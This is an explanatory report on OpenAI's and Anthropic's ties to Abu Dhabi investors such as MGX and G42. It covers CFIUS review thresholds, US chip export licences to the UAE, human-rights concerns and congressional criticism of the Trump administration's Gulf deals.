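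Adapting a chatbot to a country need not involve censorship. OpenAI's other example, a pilot for students in Estonia, uses the local curriculum. Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told The Preamble that AI attuned to people's own languages could have real value, but that partnerships with states raised serious questions about protecting human rights from government demands. Albergotti doubts that governments will control AI as tightly as they have controlled social media, because users can find ways around a model's restrictions or run an open model on their own devices. Such workarounds may reduce the harm to determined users, but they hardly justify OpenAI's part in the restrictions.

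### Kwon's bet on engagement

Kwon offered a more modest defence in an interview with WIRED in October 2025. He presented the partnerships as a bet that engagement is better than containment, and admitted that such bets sometimes fail. The argument assumes that OpenAI can influence how a government uses AI by being present in the country, and would have no influence if it stayed away.

Kwon's account of who controls the technology makes that influence harder to see. At a conference in Malaysia in May 2025, he said of partner countries, "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering" (Schwartz, 2025, *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*). He was answering a reasonable worry that poorer countries would have no say over AI made elsewhere. But when the partner is an autocracy, critics worry about its government having that control.

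Duffy objects that people have made this bet before. She told The Preamble that the days when people thought internet access would "magically open up speech" were long over. Governments learned to filter the internet and to monitor people through it. Kwon admits that engagement can go this way, so it is important to know what OpenAI would do if it did.

A supplier gains leverage from engagement only if it can credibly threaten to leave. OpenAI's February 2026 policy specifies what its models must not do, but not what would happen if a government violated those limits. OpenAI would also lose more by leaving Abu Dhabi now than it would have in 2023, because the emirate has become an investor, a customer and a site for its computers. Each new deal may give OpenAI more contact with Abu Dhabi's officials but make it less willing to confront them.

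### Washington's part in the plans

OpenAI's leaders also emphasise the US government's involvement. The company launched OpenAI for Countries "in coordination with the US government", and its security policy says it works with the agencies responsible for export controls. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, responded to critics of the Gulf projects by calling the projects "hugely beneficial for the United States", Schwartz reported.

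The United States supported AI cooperation with the UAE under Biden as well as Trump. In September 2024, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and Sheikh Tahnoon reaffirmed their countries' intention to cooperate on AI, according to the White House's *United States and United Arab Emirates Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists American reasons for cooperating that include new markets for American companies and a Gulf that relies on American instead of Chinese infrastructure.

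The US government's involvement is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI is running a private foreign policy. Elected American leaders have supported the partnership, and officials can refuse the export licences it needs. Those officials can also see intelligence about the UAE and China that OpenAI cannot.

The American government's support is a weaker answer to concerns about human rights. The government is accountable to American voters, and it can decide that a project serves the United States without asking whether it is good for people in the UAE. Its support is also not entirely independent of OpenAI's own advocacy, since the company had proposed Gulf data centres in November 2024 and urged looser limits on chip exports in March 2025. Washington may have agreed because the arguments were sound, but its agreement is not much further evidence for them.

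American approval of a data centre also does not resolve the questions raised by Sheikh Tahnoon's several posts, including how much influence MGX, the fund he chairs, should have over OpenAI.

### Anthropic's change of course

OpenAI's rival Anthropic shows how hard it has become to avoid Gulf money. In 2024 Anthropic refused investment from Saudi Arabia, but by 2026 it had accepted MGX, which is from the UAE, as a shareholder. Anthropic may not have reversed a specific policy, but it had accepted money from another Gulf monarchy.

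Anthropic continued to warn about authoritarian governments in a May 2026 policy paper, arguing that democracies must lead in AI and describing China's use of the technology to censor speech and repress dissidents. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, pointed out that the paper did not mention that an Abu Dhabi fund owned part of Anthropic, and calls this a double standard. Lehane (2026) made a similar case for OpenAI that month, urging congressional leaders to support other nations in building on AI "grounded in democratic principles".

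Anthropic most likely changed its position because competing is so expensive. Few investors can contribute much to funding rounds as large as Anthropic's. Once OpenAI and xAI had taken MGX's money, a company that refused it would have had to raise the same amount elsewhere or risk falling behind. OpenAI faces the same pressure. Its leaders may believe their arguments about China and democracy, but they would have had strong reasons to seek Abu Dhabi's money even if they didn't.

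## Which security reviews apply, and who is calling for more?

CFIUS may be able to review MGX's investments in OpenAI, and chips bound for Abu Dhabi need export licences from the Commerce Department. The Commerce Secretary sits on CFIUS, but the two decisions are separate, so CFIUS could accept MGX as a shareholder while Commerce refused chips to G42. CFIUS cannot review OpenAI's sales of services to Abu Dhabi's government, because a customer acquires no part of the company.

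### What brings an investment before CFIUS

CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign investor control of a US business. Control means the power to decide important matters, such as the budget, the sale of the main assets or the dismissal of senior managers, even if the investor never uses that power. It can come from a large block of votes, board seats or a contract, according to *§ 800.208 Control* in the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations.

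CFIUS can also review some investments that fall short of control, if the business handles critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data of US citizens. The investor must gain at least one of these rights:

- access to the company's important non-public technical information
- a board seat, an observer's place on the board, or the right to nominate a director
- a say, other than by voting its shares, in key decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data

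FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment* shows that the rule has no minimum investment size. Some investors from close allies such as Britain and Australia are exempt, but the UAE is not among the eligible countries.

The regulations include worked examples. The 4 per cent case below comes from eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations*, and the others come from the rule on control.

| Stake | Rights that come with it | Result |
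|---|---|---|
| 4% | Board observer at a maker of critical technology | No control, but CFIUS can review it |
| 7% | Can terminate the company's significant contracts | Control |
| 9% | Can veto the dismissal of senior executives | Control |
| 13% | One of seven board seats and standard minority protections | No control |
| 20% | Two standard protections and a binding promise to stay passive | No control |

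OpenAI probably counts as a sensitive business. One example in FindLaw's copy of the definition is a medical-device company that collects its customers' health information, and many people tell ChatGPT about their health. CFIUS does not appear to have ruled on this publicly.

Even when CFIUS has jurisdiction, the parties can usually choose whether to file. One exception is that an investor must file if it is acquiring at least 25 per cent of the votes in a sensitive business and a single foreign state holds at least 49 per cent of the votes in the investor. If a general partner or manager runs the investor, only the state's share of that manager counts, under eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest*. The rule could therefore still cover MGX's new fund if pension funds supplied most of the cash, as long as Abu Dhabi owned the manager.

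Another exception, which has no 25 per cent floor, applies to companies that develop a critical technology they would need US permission to export to the investor. With a few exemptions, an investor that gains control of such a company, or any of the lesser rights listed above, must file at least 30 days before the deal closes. If OpenAI had technology of this kind, a board observer's seat for MGX could be enough to require a filing.

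Many companies file voluntarily, because a clearance limits what CFIUS can do about the deal later. Deals that nobody reports stay open to review indefinitely. A full filing leads to a 45-day review, often followed by a 45-day investigation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026). CFIUS can then impose conditions or recommend that the president block the deal. In 2025 it imposed conditions in 25 of the 207 cases with a full filing. Presidents have blocked only 11 deals since 1990, although some investors withdraw before a decision.

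### What $5 billion buys

Suppose an Abu Dhabi fund buys $5 billion of OpenAI's existing shares at the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion. It gets

$5 billion ÷ $500 billion = 1 per cent

of the company. If every share carried one vote, the fund would have to spend $125 billion to reach the 25 per cent threshold, which is about two and a half times the size of MGX's new fund. At the valuation OpenAI sought in autumn 2026, it would cost more than $300 billion. So the filing rule for state-backed investors is very unlikely to catch MGX.

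CFIUS's jurisdiction therefore depends on the rights that come with the shares. If the fund gets only ordinary votes and access to financial accounts, CFIUS probably can't review the purchase. If the fund also gets a board observer, CFIUS can review the purchase, provided OpenAI is a sensitive business. A veto over the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive could amount to control even with a 1 per cent stake, because control is defined as the power to decide important matters, with no minimum stake.

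CFIUS also considers whether several foreign investors belong to the same state or have agreed to act together. That matters for OpenAI's current funding round because MGX is investing as part of a UAE group. By 6 November 2026 the group had promised several billion dollars, while SoftBank and Coatue were each discussing hundreds of millions, according to TMTPost's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方，软银和Coatue拟各投资数亿美元*. The group's combined stake would be tiny, but CFIUS could consider its members' rights together.

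### What is public about MGX's rights

Neither OpenAI nor MGX appears to have disclosed whether MGX has a board observer, access to technical information or a veto over any decision. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation kept the right to appoint the company's directors. That makes a board seat for MGX less likely but doesn't rule out an observer or a private agreement to share information.

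MGX's rights in Stargate are equally unclear. It may own a much larger share of that venture than of OpenAI. But CFIUS reviews investments in existing US businesses, and Stargate was a new company when MGX agreed to fund it. The Congressional Research Service notes a similar complaint about Chinese investment, that CFIUS's powers may not cover investments in new operations.

Outsiders cannot learn from CFIUS whether it has reviewed these partnerships. The law forbids it to disclose what companies file, and it will not confirm that a filing exists, even after a case has closed. CFIUS keeps filings confidential because it relies on companies to come forward voluntarily, and they would be less willing to do so if their business plans might become public. The companies themselves may disclose a review, so OpenAI or MGX could settle the matter with a short statement. Until then, the lack of an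 announced review is very weak evidence that none took place.

### Rain AI, Cerebras and TikTok

The US government has forced a Gulf investor out of an AI company before. In November 2023 Bloomberg reported that officials had made Prosperity7, a venture capital fund backed by the Saudi state oil company Aramco, sell its shares in Rain AI. Rain was a Californian start-up designing AI chips, and Altman had personally invested in it. Prosperity7 had invested the year before, so the case shows that CFIUS can undo a minority investment after it has closed.

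G42 had more success with Cerebras, an American chipmaker that competes with Nvidia. In October 2024, a CFIUS review of G42's stake held up Cerebras's planned stock-market listing. CFIUS cleared the investment in March 2025, two months after President Trump took office. *American National Security for Sale*, a June 2026 report by the Democratic minority on the Senate Banking Committee, lists the clearance among the favours it says the administration did for the UAE. CFIUS doesn't publish its reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether G42 accepted conditions or the new officials took a more relaxed view. The length of the review suggests that CFIUS took the risks seriously at some stage.

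TikTok may be the closer comparison, because it and OpenAI both hold a great deal of information about Americans. MGX acquired 15 per cent of TikTok's US business in January 2026, in a sale that needed the US government's approval. The Trump administration has therefore already accepted MGX as a large shareholder in a sensitive company.

People disagree about how much politics affects these decisions. O'Melveny's *A New Paradigm for CFIUS* (2025), written by lawyers who advise companies on these reviews, argues that political considerations have increasingly influenced them under both parties. It suggests that investors ask whether their country is negotiating a trade deal with the administration, and whether officials could use the review as leverage. Those questions would clearly apply to investors from the UAE, which has made a huge investment pledge. Courts cannot reconsider the merits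 of a CFIUS decision, so a company that thinks politics decided its case has few options.

### A faster route for frequent investors

In May 2025 the Treasury announced a "Known Investor Program", which would collect information about frequent foreign investors before they file. The UAE had lobbied for a quicker process, according to the Senate Democrats' report, and was among the five countries with the most filings in 2024. Under the draft criteria in CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS*, an investor would qualify if it:

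- had at least three cleared deals in the past three years and expected to file another within 12 months
- had a clean record with CFIUS
- had only limited ties to adversary countries, for example no adversary holding above 10 per cent and no adversary right to appoint directors

MGX invests often enough that it might qualify for the programme, but the Treasury keeps the names of the investors in its pilot secret. CFIUS says the programme will not change its jurisdiction or the legal process. The programme would mainly speed up its review of the investor. CFIUS would still have to assess what damage an investor could do with access to the particular company, which is probably the harder part in OpenAI's case.

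The full programme has not started. The Treasury asked for public comments in February 2026, and in September an official said it expected to introduce the programme in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*). The programme therefore cannot explain how MGX obtained its existing OpenAI shares, unless MGX took part in the pilot.

### G42 and the export of chips

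The argument over exports has centred on G42, which has done business with Chinese companies including Huawei. American officials once considered putting G42 on the Commerce Department's list of companies that need special permission to receive US technology. To gain access to that technology, G42 promised to sell its Chinese holdings. But it transferred its China fund to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, according to a 2024 Bloomberg report that the Senate Democrats cite. Because the holdings stayed in Abu Dhabi, the transfer is weak evidence of a break with China.

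The Democrats also repeat a more serious allegation, that US intelligence caught G42 supplying American technology that helped China improve its missiles. They cite an October 2025 Financial Times article, whose headline attributes the claim to Biden's spies but calls it "UAE technology". The difference matters because American export controls apply mainly to American technology. The intelligence is secret, but if it is right, the fear of leaks surrounding Altman's chip plan in 2024 had some basis in what G42 had already done.

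#### The exchange of May 2025

In May 2025 the Trump administration scrapped a Biden-era rule that would have capped the UAE's purchases of advanced chips. It also reached a preliminary agreement to let the country import up to 500,000 of the chips a year, with a fifth going to G42. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned that the Gulf deals "could very well be dangerous" because nobody had explained how the Saudis and Emiratis would keep the chips from the Chinese Communist Party.

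Sacks, the White House adviser, wrote on X that he was "genuinely perplexed" by such criticism. Altman replied that the deals were "extremely smart" and that he was sorry "naive people are giving you grief", midian182 reported in TechSpot's *Sam Altman defends Trump's AI chip deals with UAE and Saudi Arabia*. OpenAI announced Stargate UAE that same month, so Altman had a direct interest in the policy he was praising. He didn't address Schumer's question about what the safeguards were in that reply.

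Sacks gave a fuller answer in January 2026, Combs reports in *UAE partnership will help US win AI race, says Trump adviser*. He said detailed security agreements and a "trust but verify" approach would protect the technology. He also said that critics talk about chips as if they were diamonds that someone could smuggle in a suitcase, but that the latest AI computers are "giant mainframes" and easy to inspect.

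This answers the worry about smuggling fairly well, because an inspector can count the machines in a building and it would be hard to remove many unnoticed. It is a weaker answer to the worry that Chinese users could rent time on the machines, because an inspector would have to check who the customers were and what they were running. How well the agreements deal with such rentals depends on terms Sacks did not describe.

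#### The first licence

On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the export of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to G42. That is about a third of the 100,000 a year G42 would receive under the preliminary agreement, so the government could still refuse the rest. In January G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, described this as a partnership "built on trust" and said the chips would go to the Abu Dhabi campus to serve customers such as Microsoft and OpenAI.

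OpenAI therefore depends on G42's reputation in Washington. If the Commerce Department lost confidence in G42 and refused further licences, OpenAI could lose computing capacity it was counting on, even if OpenAI itself had followed every rule.

In February 2026 G42 offered more safeguards, announcing a framework for tracking and protecting American chips as part of a State Department effort to secure AI supply chains. The Senate Democrats object that this lets G42 help write the standards it will have to meet. The concern is fair, but a data centre's operator has to carry out most of the checks there anyway. It would matter more whether American officials or independent auditors could verify the results.

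#### The threat from Iran

Export licences do little to protect the Abu Dhabi site from missiles. Iran threatened the site during the 2026 war. The computers' size, which Sacks cites as a safeguard against smuggling, also makes them hard to move out of danger. The UAE's plan to spread the campus over several sites would reduce the damage from a single strike but give inspectors more places to visit.

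### What critics have asked for

No member of Congress appears to have publicly and formally requested a CFIUS review of MGX's investment in OpenAI or Stargate. The best-known request about Emirati money concerns World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family partly owns.

Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, an investment vehicle backed by Sheikh Tahnoon reportedly agreed to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty for $500 million. Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, Democratic senators on the banking committee, wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the deal on 13 February 2026 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They asked him to confirm that CFIUS would decide whether the deal required a review and, if so, carry out a full and unbiased investigation. They also asked whether the parties had filed with CFIUS, whether CFIUS had fast-tracked the deal,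 and whether Bessent had discussed it with the White House, and requested answers by 5 March.

The case for a review is much stronger for World Liberty than for MGX's stake in OpenAI. The buyer reportedly got nearly half of World Liberty and two of its five board seats, which went to people who also held senior posts at G42. World Liberty also collects customers' personal data. The senators did not ask about the different legal question raised by a stake of around 1 per cent in OpenAI with unknown rights.

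Members of Congress have raised concerns about much smaller stakes. A week earlier, the same senators had warned that Chinese investors in SpaceX might gain access to non-public information about its contracts or suppliers, according to Senator Warren's office (2026). The same argument could apply to a UAE shareholder in OpenAI. Warren has also written to OpenAI about its finances, describing how Microsoft and Nvidia were both investors in the company and suppliers to it, but that letter was not a request to CFIUS.

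The Senate Democrats' June 2026 report made a broader accusation of a possible "pay to play" scheme. It cited ten decisions since Trump took office that benefited the UAE, including the Cerebras clearance, the known-investor programme and the chip licence for G42. It also cited the money the Trump family earned when MGX used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The Democrats did not ask for a review of MGX's OpenAI shares in the list of decisions. They described Sheikh Tahnoon as the owner of MGX, not just its chairman.

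The White House has said that Trump's children manage his business interests in a trust and that there is no conflict of interest. But the trust doesn't remove the conflict, since his family still profits from the business and he can still see who its investors are. The administration's reason for the chip deals, as Sacks gave it in January 2026, is that the United States will have won the AI race if the whole world uses American chips and models in five years. That would be a reason to approve the exports even if no Emirati had invested in World Liberty, so the order of events in the Democrats' report can't show which motive was decisive.
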